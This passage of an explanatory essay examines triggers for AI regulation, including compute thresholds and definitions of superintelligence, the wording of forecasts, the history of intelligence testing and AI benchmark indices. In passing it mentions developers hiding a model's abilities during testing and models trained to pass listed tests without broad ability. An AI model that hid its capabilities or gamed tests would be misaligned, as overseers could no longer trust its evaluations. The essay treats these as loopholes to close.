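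For such a promise to work, the teams need a trigger, an observable event or quantity that determines when a duty applies. Both teams must be able to check it, since neither will trust the other's word. It also has to apply to everyone who might not cooperate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

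A trigger doesn't have to be a definition. A school can send home every child with a temperature above 38 degrees without defining illness that way. It uses the threshold because a teacher can check it with a thermometer and it is right often enough to be useful.

### Counting operations

The most popular trigger for AI rules is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take about twelve days to reach that number. That many chips fill a building and use a great deal of electricity, and an inspector can look for both.

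Two American bills use the same training threshold. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers could not train or modify such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Both bills went to committee.

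In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) published a draft treaty with a lower limit, which would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. A developer can stay under a limit on training compute by training a small model to imitate a large one that somebody else has already trained, or by letting a modest model spend much longer on each answer, which requires no further training. Several smaller models working together may do what one large model could. A developer that keeps its own compute records can also leave some of the training out of them.

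A fixed compute limit also goes out of date. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A system that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would need a tenth as many a little over three years from now, and about a thousandth as many in ten years. The limit would then miss systems as capable as those it was meant to catch. As chips became cheaper, more ordinary products would also cross the limit, and regulators would spend their time on systems that nobody is worried about.

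The drafters knew this. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it, while a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Under the House bill, the head of the new department would adjust the number every year. The draft treaty would also restrict some research into more efficient methods, because they would undermine the limit. But whoever adjusts the number has to decide what it is supposed to track. A school can tell whether 38 degrees is too low by checking how many of the children it sent home were ill, but a regulator needs evidence of danger other than compute to tell whether 10<sup>25</sup> is too low. A compute threshold therefore only postpones the question of what to measure.

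### Words, panels and profits

A rule can instead be triggered by the capability people worry about. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it.

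This is enough for a petition, because the people who sign it need only agree on a direction, but it would be hard to enforce as a law. A developer could build a machine far better than people at science, strategy and hacking, leave it bad at writing poetry, and argue that it did not outperform people at essentially everything. The developer could also have the machine tested in a way that hid its abilities. The conditions for lifting the ban need a definition too, since nobody has said what share of scientists makes a consensus.

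The bills from Sanders and Casar partly close the first loophole. As The Standard describes them, a machine counts as artificial superintelligence if it is better than people at most kinds of thinking, or if it is able to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The second condition doesn't mention intelligence, so it could cover the kind of program that worried Sotos, which is brilliant at biology and hopeless at everything else.

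But the second half is also harder to check than the first. Nobody can safely test directly whether a machine could destroy humanity, so a court would have to rely on a prediction, and expert witnesses would disagree. The answer would also depend heavily on access, since the same program might be capable of it in one laboratory and not in another. The ban would also cover systems that could help create such AI, which might include any good programming assistant. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

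Microsoft's original partnership agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and it left OpenAI's board to decide when the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to announce AGI early, and Microsoft had a financial reason to dispute the announcement. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that the companies had privately agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about 100 billion dollars in profit.

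Accountants can check a profit, but profit is a poor measure of an AI system's ability. A company can lower its profits by cutting prices or spending more on research. A modest program with a billion customers might earn 100 billion dollars, while a machine that could design weapons might earn nothing because its owner kept it private. This may not matter in a contract that divides money between two companies, since money was their main concern, but profit would be a poor way for a treaty to determine when the world is in danger.

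In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms so that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. They also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel takes the decision away from the interested party, but its members still need a standard, and the outcome may depend on who sits on it. Extending Microsoft's rights past AGI probably helped more, because it left the companies less to fight about, and others who can't agree on a trigger can sometimes make less depend on it too.

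### "Super Intelligence" in American law

The United States government has so far done the opposite, using a grand term with an ordinary meaning. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), "Super Intelligence" in the September order means, for now, the same thing as "artificial intelligence" in the 2020 statute. That definition, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarizes, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It therefore includes a program that recommends films, which is nowhere near a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

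The order did define the term, but so broadly that almost everything qualifies, so the definition can't be used to identify dangerous machines. Its phrase about objectives set by people also fits badly with the most serious warnings. If a machine began to choose its own objectives, as Müller and Cannon think a sufficiently intelligent one might, a lawyer could argue that it was no longer a Super Intelligence.

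The science adviser's proposal has to say whether a new definition should modify, expand or replace the old one. Arnold & Porter point out that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under the laws that use it. If Congress replaced the old definition with the researchers' meaning, laws written for today's AI systems might apply to no existing system. Federal terms could also come to differ from those in state laws and international standards, which Mondaq identifies as a risk for companies that have to follow all three.

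The conflicting meanings of "superintelligence" are already awkward. Sanders introduced his bill to ban artificial superintelligence six days before the president announced an era of Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* warns of confusion with the scientists' term for machines that surpass people at every task. Someone who read that the government was promoting Super Intelligence while a senator wanted to imprison people for building superintelligence could easily think the two terms meant the same thing. Eden found the same problem with "singularity".

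Since then, the president has done more to enforce the word than to explain it. On October 8 he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", according to Arnold & Porter. He later said the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he did not say who would have to use it or how the commission would require it.

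The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology executives signed with the president on the day of the order, does not define super intelligence. The term appears only in the title, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models". Each company promises to monitor what its models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are to check that these controls work.

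People can establish whether a model has broken into another company's computers without deciding how intelligent the model is. In this respect the accord has a better trigger than many laws, but it applies only after the break-in. The word "frontier" also has the same defect as "advanced", because a company could decide that its own model was not at the frontier. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Six companies could therefore pass six different audits, and the results would not show which company was safest.

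This matters less while the accord is voluntary, because a company that disagrees about what a word covers can do as it likes. But the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. A law would have to specify which models it covers, who counts as an independent auditor and what happens to a company that fails. Developers have started on part of this by setting danger thresholds for particular abilities, which depend on test results.

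### Forecasts in two wordings

A forecast needs a definition even though, unlike a law, it doesn't bind anyone. A prediction that "AGI will arrive by 2040" can't turn out right or wrong until someone says what would count as AGI. Wording can also change experts' predictions by decades, even when they have the definition in front of them.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from late 2023. The research group AI Impacts asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first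 by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

This gap of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what is left for a person to do. Reaching the first milestone should therefore mean reaching the second, or nearly reaching it. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to be due to more cautious researchers getting the question about occupations.

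The difference probably comes from what the words bring to mind. Respondents who got the second question had to think first about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of practical obstacles. Someone who reads "every task" may think of the kind of task that computers already do. Even a smaller change affected the answers, which implied later dates when the survey named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year.

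In the previous survey, in 2022, the same two questions produced dates of 2060 and 2164. Between the surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a subject of everyday conversation. The first date moved 13 years closer and the second 48 years closer. Both shifts are large, but smaller than the 69-year gap between the two wordings in the later survey.

This only partly supports the fourth view. Forecasters need a common definition, but AI Impacts gave its respondents explicit ones and their answers were still inconsistent. A definition establishes what a question is about, but people may not think through everything it implies.

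### Questions that someone can settle

Forecasting sites try to do better by attaching a resolution rule to each question, which states in advance what evidence will settle it. Metaculus, where members of the public make forecasts and the site combines them, has two well-known questions about general AI. Both require a single system to pass several tests:

| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general AI system" |
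|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and sound |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and the mathematics part of a college entrance exam | A large set of exam questions across many subjects, and difficult programming problems |
| Acting | Exploring the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice | Assembling a detailed model car from its parts and instructions |

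Forecasters on Metaculus have generally expected the second system several years after the first. Someone who reads only that "Metaculus predicts AGI" in a given year cannot tell which system is meant. Much of the difference may come from the requirement to assemble a model car, which takes physical dexterity as well as reasoning. A machine that outperformed every scientist but could not assemble the car would not count as general under the second definition, though most people who worry about AI would already be very worried about it.

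These rules can go out of date as well. The Loebner Prize contest has ended, so someone has to judge whether another conversation test is close enough. Developers can also train a system for the listed tests, and it might then pass them all without having the broad ability that the list was supposed to indicate. This is the old problem of construct validity. Forecasters also have to guess how the site's staff will interpret the rule.

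In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The typical superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record at predicting events, put the chance at about a fifth by 2050 and about three-quarters by 2100. Relying on Bostrom's judgment avoids a fixed list of criteria that could go out of date, because he can take new developments into account. But two superforecasters who expected the same machines could still give different answers if one thought Bostrom would be harder to convince.

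No one can say exactly how much of the disagreement about AI timelines is verbal, but we could learn more by asking the same people to forecast several wordings side by side. If an optimist and a pessimist are twenty years apart on "AGI" but only two years apart on when a machine will assemble the model car, they mostly disagree about what "AGI" means. A twenty-year gap on the car as well would mean that they disagree about what will happen, and they could start comparing their reasons.

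## How human intelligence came to be measured without an agreed definition

French schools once needed a rule that someone could apply, much as forecasters do now. In 1904 the minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on Parisian schoolchildren who couldn't keep up with their lessons. The commission wanted special classes for these children, so someone had to identify them. Binet (1905) explained in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* that doctors relied heavily on parents, who had reasons to mislead them. Some parents would claim that a child understood everything so that he could stay in an ordinary school, while others might even coach him to seem slow so that he would get free board and lodging in an institution.

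Binet and a young physician, Théodore Simon, put together thirty short tests in rough order of difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In another, the examiner holds out a piece of chocolate and a cube of white wood to see whether the child can tell which is food. In the hardest, the child has to explain the difference between abstract words such as "boredom" and "weariness". According to Minton's (1998) introduction to the paper, Binet and Simon tried tests on children from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums, and kept the tests that clearly separated slow learners from the rest.

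Francis Galton had earlier started from the theory that intelligence depended on sharp senses, so he measured things like eyesight. The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell took up the idea, but he and his students found that such measurements were unrelated to grades, and by 1901 most psychologists had given up on the approach.

Binet called his scale "not a theoretical work", though he thought intelligence consisted mainly of judgment, or good sense. He mentions a girl whose memory was much better than his own but who had very little judgment. Schools could use his tests without sharing this opinion, as long as the tests picked out the right children. The scale put children in order, which makes it an ordinal scale in Stevens's terms. Binet considered this good enough for practical purposes, though he denied that the scale measured intelligence as a ruler measures length.

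### What the experts said

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, in which fourteen leading investigators gave their views on what intelligence was. Thorndike defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". He thought it unwise to spend much time separating intelligence sharply from other qualities, such as persistence or an interest in mental work. In his view, a test score was valuable for predicting how well someone would do at other intellectual tasks. He thought a 12-year-old's score would predict book-learning rather accurately, thinking about machines or crops less accurately, and understanding of other people perhaps less accurately still.

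Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with 24 experts, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, report that both groups emphasized learning and adapting to one's environment. The later group also emphasized understanding and controlling one's own thinking.

Between the two surveys, psychologists gave millions of tests. Edwin Boring had offered them a way to proceed in 1923, when he wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test." He described this definition as a narrow starting point, to use until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. Sternberg and Kaufman call it empty and circular, which it would be if Boring had meant it as a full account of the word. Boring also wished psychologists had picked a more technical term than "intelligence," because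 people took a low score as a judgment of the whole mind. Yet some competent army surgeons did badly on the army's intelligence tests, and nobody doubted the surgeons' value.

Psychologists are closer to agreement now. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* reports that the definition of intelligence as a very general mental capability has had widespread but not unanimous support since the mid-1990s. Sternberg remains unpersuaded, and in 2024 he compared the search for a definition to the quest for the Holy Grail, according to Progress Focused's *Why a universal definition of intelligence is impossible* (2024).

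Ideas of intelligence differ more widely outside psychology. Sternberg and Kaufman write that *ngware*, a word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, means being prudent and cautious, especially in social relationships. They also report that parents from different ethnic groups in San Jose, California, had different ideas of what made a child intelligent, and that children did better at school if their group's ideas were closer to the teachers'.

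### Spearman's correlations

While Binet was sorting children, the English psychologist Charles Spearman was investigating whether people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. He used the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 when there is no such tendency, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. *General Intelligence* (Spearman, 1904) compared pupils' rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical talent, and their ability to tell two notes apart. Each pair of these six measures was positively correlated, giving fifteen positive correlations in all. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even mathematics and music correlated at 0.51.

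Spearman realized that measurement errors make correlations look weaker than they are. He tested his method of correcting for this by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, the woman's rounds correlated with each other at 0.36, and the man's rounds correlated with the woman's at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1, which is correct because they had aimed at the same bands.

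He concluded that all these activities depend on one common function, which psychologists now call the general factor, or *g*, and that each also depends on something specific to it. He deliberately put off explaining what this function was. He pointed out that physicists studying electricity also "precisely measure things whose real nature is concealed from view".

His evidence was thin. The figures for music came from only 22 pupils, so an observed correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. But later researchers kept finding positive correlations between different kinds of mental tests in far larger samples, and this is now one of the best-established results in psychology.

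### Three tests and one factor

Factor analysis is a way to find out whether a few hidden quantities could account for many correlations. Suppose a large group of people takes tests of vocabulary, puzzles and arithmetic. Vocabulary and puzzle scores correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and arithmetic at 0.48, and puzzles and arithmetic at 0.42.

If a single factor accounts for all three correlations, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. We don't know the loadings, but we can recover them. Multiply the two correlations that involve vocabulary and divide by the one that doesn't:

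(0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

The loadings for puzzles and arithmetic each appear once above the line and once below, so they cancel, leaving the vocabulary loading squared. The vocabulary loading is therefore √0.64, or 0.8. Dividing 0.56 by 0.8 gives 0.7 for puzzles, and dividing 0.48 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for arithmetic. As a check, 0.7 × 0.6 is 0.42, the correlation between puzzles and arithmetic. The square of each loading is the share of the variation in scores that the factor accounts for, which is 64 percent for vocabulary but only 36 percent for arithmetic.

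This check was bound to succeed, because we calculated three loadings from three correlations. Adding a fourth test could show that the theory is wrong. If a memory test has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If memory and arithmetic correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.30, they would have to share something else, such as the ability to hold numbers in mind.

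### IQ as a rank

In 1908 Binet and Simon rearranged their tests by age, assigning a test to the six-year level if at least 75 percent of six-year-olds passed it. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. Later psychologists called this level a "mental age," divided it by the child's real age, and multiplied by 100 to get an intelligence quotient, or IQ, which for this child is 133.

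The calculation breaks down for adults. Boring reported that scores on the army's tests stopped improving at about fourteen, on average. Someone with a mental age of fourteen would therefore have an IQ of 100 at fourteen and 50 at twenty-eight, without having lost any ability. (When newspapers lamented that Americans were a nation of fourteen-year-olds, Boring replied that in height they were a nation of twenty-year-olds.)

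Modern tests still report an IQ but no longer calculate it by division. Testers give the test to a large sample of people of each age, a step called norming. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, within one standard deviation of the average. About one person in 740 scores 145 or higher, at least three standard deviations above the average.

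An IQ therefore indicates where someone ranks. About one person in 260 scores 140 or more, and about one in 44 scores 70 or less, but a score of 140 doesn't make someone twice as intelligent as a person who scores 70. The zero is a convention, as it is on the Celsius scale, and an IQ of zero would only mean a score nearly seven standard deviations below average.

In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann objected that people mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because both produce numbers. A foot rule measures length the same way on soldiers and bricks, but an IQ has meaning only relative to the people used to norm the test. If everyone became twice as fast at every question, the average would still be 100 once the test was renormed. Very high scores also have little data behind them, since a norming sample of 2,200 people would contain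 only about three who scored 145 or more, and no population has ever existed in which anyone could rank high enough for an IQ of 1,000.

### When equal scores mean different things

A test is reliable if it gives much the same result when the same person takes it again. If repeated scores correlate at 0.9, the test's reliability is 0.9 and the typical error is 15 × √(1 − 0.9), or a little under five points. Someone whose score over many attempts would average 110 could score 103 one day and 116 another. A reliable test may still not be valid for its purpose. Measuring heads with a tape gives very reliable results, for example, but would be a poor way to choose students.

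Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. Suppose the expected score in one town is 50 plus 10 times a person's ability, but in another it is 45 plus 10 times their ability, because some questions mention things that people there rarely see. The test ranks people correctly within each town, but people in the second town score five points lower on average than equally able people in the first, so comparing the towns' averages is misleading. If each unit of ability also added only 5 points in the second town instead of 10, score differences within one town could not be compared with those within the other either.

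Sternberg and Kaufman note that average scores differ between ethnic groups and that the scores alone aren't enough to interpret the difference. The groups may differ in ability, the test may be biased, or the groups' schooling may have differed. Testing for invariance helps detect bias, but it can't explain why any real difference in ability arose.

Differences in scores between generations give the clearest reason for caution when comparing populations. In the 1980s, the political scientist James Flynn drew attention to a rise in scores on the same tests in many countries, of roughly three IQ points per decade. Testers reset the average to 100 whenever they renorm a test, which hides this "Flynn effect". If the rise had continued at that rate, someone who scores 100 by today's norms would score about 115 by the norms of fifty years ago.

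Three points per decade comes to 30 over a century. Taken at face value, this means that the average person a hundred years earlier would score 70 by the later norms, about the level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Flynn had good reason to find this impossible to believe. The gains were large on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic, which isn't what we would expect if general intelligence had simply risen. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues compared generations in five sets of data and found that measurement invariance did not hold. So part of the rise probably came from changes in how the tests worked, for example because schooling had made people more used to abstract puzzles. Real improvements in reasoning may account for some of the rest.

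### Broad abilities

The Flynn effect is easier to understand if people have several abilities that can change separately. The most widely used account of these abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. It groups narrow abilities, such as spelling or remembering a list of digits, into broad ones, including reasoning about new problems (fluid intelligence), acquired knowledge (crystallized intelligence), short-term memory, processing speed and visual thinking. The top level is *g*. Raymond Cattell and John Horn distinguished fluid from crystallized intelligence, and John Carroll arrived at the three levels after reanalyzing more than 460 sets of test results.

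The distinction matters when comparing people of different ages, because fluid reasoning usually begins to decline in early adulthood, while knowledge keeps growing for decades. A single score can hide this, since a 60-year-old and a 25-year-old might earn the same one by doing well on different questions.

*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with Spearman's general intelligence, or *g*, at the top. Horn disagreed, accepting the broad abilities but thinking that *g* was a product of the statistics. Even a psychologist who accepts *g* has reason to look at the abilities below it. William Stern, the German psychologist who proposed dividing mental age by real age, cautioned in 1938 that an IQ was only "a first crude approximation", as quoted in *William Stern*, a recent reassessment of his work.

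### What *g* is

Spearman suspected that *g* was a kind of "mental energy" but had trouble defining it, according to Science News' *Essence of g*. Psychologists who think *g* is a real common cause now look for it in properties of the whole brain, such as how fast or how efficiently it processes information. If they are right, improving that property should improve performance on every test, with the largest gains on tests with the highest *g* loadings.

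Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, argued in 1916 that Spearman's correlations could arise without any such cause. He proposed that the mind contains many small processes and that each test draws on a different sample of them. Suppose there are 10,000 equally important processes, and being good at one is unrelated to being good at another. The vocabulary test uses 6,400 of them at random, the puzzles 4,900 and the arithmetic 3,600. Vocabulary and puzzles will share about 3,136 processes by chance. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, which is 3,136 / 5,600, or 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.48 and 0.42 for the other two pairs. These are the same correlations that fitted a single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

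Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more specific version in 2016. They argue that many different tests use some of the same processes for controlling attention and holding information in mind. A weakness in one of these processes can be a bottleneck. For example, someone who loses track of the question will get it wrong however well they reason. On this account, *g* summarizes the overlap between tests and isn't itself an ability.

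A third explanation is that abilities help one another to grow. A child with a good memory learns more words, and knowing more words makes it easier to follow an argument. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues simulated minds whose abilities started out unrelated but helped one another develop. By simulated adulthood, all the abilities correlated positively. Some direct evidence comes from a study in which Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested several hundred young people twice. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary.

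Correlations from a single round of testing can't show which of these explanations is true, and more than one may be. They all lead to the same predictions about who will do well on which tests, so an employer can ignore the dispute, but they lead to different predictions about the effects of training. Training one ability in childhood might improve others if abilities strengthen one another, but it would have little wider effect if they share a single cause that the training doesn't change. None of the explanations implies that the same factor would appear in a mind that was built and trained differently.

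### Predicting job performance

Thorndike thought the value of a score lies in what it predicts, and job performance is an obvious thing to predict. For more than twenty years the standard figure came from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who estimated in 1998 that scores on tests of general mental ability correlate with job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022).

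The dispute is about how to correct the correlation between test scores and job performance. If a company hires only high scorers, its employees' scores will be similar, and the correlation will be weaker among them than among all the applicants. (Spearman had used this argument in 1904 to explain away weak correlations among students at Columbia University.) Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues explain that the size of the adjustment came mostly from studies that tested people when they applied for a job. But about 80 percent of studies test existing employees, whom the company had usually hired on other grounds, so their scores vary almost as much as the applicants'. Applying the large adjustment to these studies inflated the correlation.

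*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the older corrections and the higher figure. Sackett and colleagues had answered a similar critique by pointing out that a large adjustment for existing employees would be right only in the unusual case where the company had hired them with something very similar to the test and accepted no more than about a tenth of applicants. Such hiring does seem unlikely to have been typical. But researchers seldom know exactly how the employees in a study were hired, so the true figure remains uncertain.

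A correlation is hard to picture, so the table also gives the chance that someone who scores above average on the test will be an above-average worker, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Without the test, the chance would be 50 percent.

| Source of estimate | Correlation | Chance that an above-average scorer is an above-average worker |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% |
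| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 60% |
| 113 studies from this century | 0.23 | 57% |

Even the lowest of these could help an employer who hires thousands of people, but it's a weak basis for judging one applicant. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, did better, with an average of 0.42. Sackett and colleagues add that mental ability has long been a stronger predictor of how well people learn, including in job training, although nobody had yet checked those figures for the same mistake.

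The lowest estimate may reflect a change in work more than a fault in the tests. Schmidt and Hunter's data were at least fifty years old and came mostly from manufacturing. Employers now also judge people on teamwork, which probably depends less on the abilities the tests measure.

Schools and employers found intelligence tests useful before psychologists agreed on a definition because they could compare scores with how people did in the classroom or at work. But a comparison made in one population doesn't automatically carry over to another. Boring applied this point to animals in 1923. He argued that an animal learning its way through a maze uses a special ability, and perhaps some of the common factor too. He would not count the maze as a test of intelligence until correlations showed that it was one.

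## How AI benchmarks turn test results into a measure of ability

Developers measure what AI systems can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a set of tasks becomes a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts it as a shared way to compare methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that companies run benchmarks throughout the development of a model (a trained AI system) because they are a fairly cheap and quick way to check its performance. Boring's doubt about the maze also applies to benchmarks, since a model can be good at one without being good at much else.

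### From a set of tasks to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, to separate what a benchmark is meant to measure from how it measures it. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model answers the problems, and its score is the share of its answers that exactly match the key. But the model also has to read each problem correctly and do the arithmetic, so a low score might reflect bad arithmetic more than bad reasoning.

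Bean and colleagues worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks for language models, the AI systems that work with text. About 78 percent came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. About 12 percent took all their tasks from data that was easy to get, and another 27 percent took some. Relying on such data can distort a score. For example, if a benchmark reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, so a model that does well may still fail with larger numbers.

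Exact matching is the most common way to grade answers, and 81 percent of the benchmarks used it at least in part. It is quick, but a model that answers "one half" when the key has "0.5" gets no credit. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required answers in a special format, which some models have trouble producing.

The number of attempts also affects the score. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it gets five attempts and needs only one success, its chance of passing is 83 percent. If it must succeed all five times, its chance is about 0.2 percent. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and reported that it answered 62.5 percent of the questions on a benchmark of spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. If the questions were equally hard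 and the attempts independent, the model would answer about 91 percent correctly on a single attempt.

Luck also affects scores. If two models each have an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly on a 100-question test, their scores will differ by six points or more about a third of the time. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks in the review used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. About a third compared models with people, and the result of such a comparison depends on which people took the test, since a model that beats the average adult at algebra may be far worse than a mathematician.

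The review covers benchmarks from leading academic conferences, so it may miss those that companies publish without peer review. When two reviewers checked the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. But just over half of the benchmarks came with any evidence of their validity, and disagreement over how to classify a few of them would not change that share much.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

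Developers keep replacing benchmarks with harder ones as models improve, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may never have taken the same test. The research organization Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare them anyway. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

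1 / (1 + e<sup>−(C − D)</sup>)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. A model with a C of 2 should score 88 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, 50 percent on one with a difficulty of 2, and 5 percent on one with a difficulty of 5.

Nobody knows C or D in advance, so Epoch AI has to work backward from the scores. Suppose three models have taken two tests between them:

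| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B | Ability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

We first set the difficulty of test A at 0. The old model scored 50 percent on it, so its ability is also 0. The middle model scored 88 percent, which gives it an ability of 2. It scored 27 percent on test B, which means its ability is 1 below that test's difficulty, so test B has a difficulty of 3. The new model scored 73 percent on test B, which puts its ability 1 above the test's difficulty, at 4. We can therefore estimate that the old and new models are 4 apart, although they never took the same test.

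Real scores don't fit together so neatly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best predicted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They also gave each benchmark a slope, a number that multiplies C − D. A benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

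Adding 100 to every C and D doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if we multiply every C and D by 10 and divide the slopes by 10. The index therefore has no true zero or natural unit, like the Celsius scale. Epoch AI fixed the scale by choosing values of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

This makes ratios between models' scores meaningless. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 66 percent higher. On the published index they score about 126 and 150, so GPT-5 is only 19 percent higher. Comparing gaps makes more sense. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 4 times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first scale, and about 4.6 times on the index. The two figures would match exactly if Epoch AI had used the same data for both. Rates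 of progress can also be compared, and Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024.

Even the gaps between models depend on the assumption that scores follow this S-shaped curve. A different curve would probably keep the models in much the same order but widen some gaps and narrow others.

An index value becomes easier to understand when we look at how models with that value did on particular tests. These figures come from the data that Epoch AI publishes:

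| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME (competition math) | FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 (much harder math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

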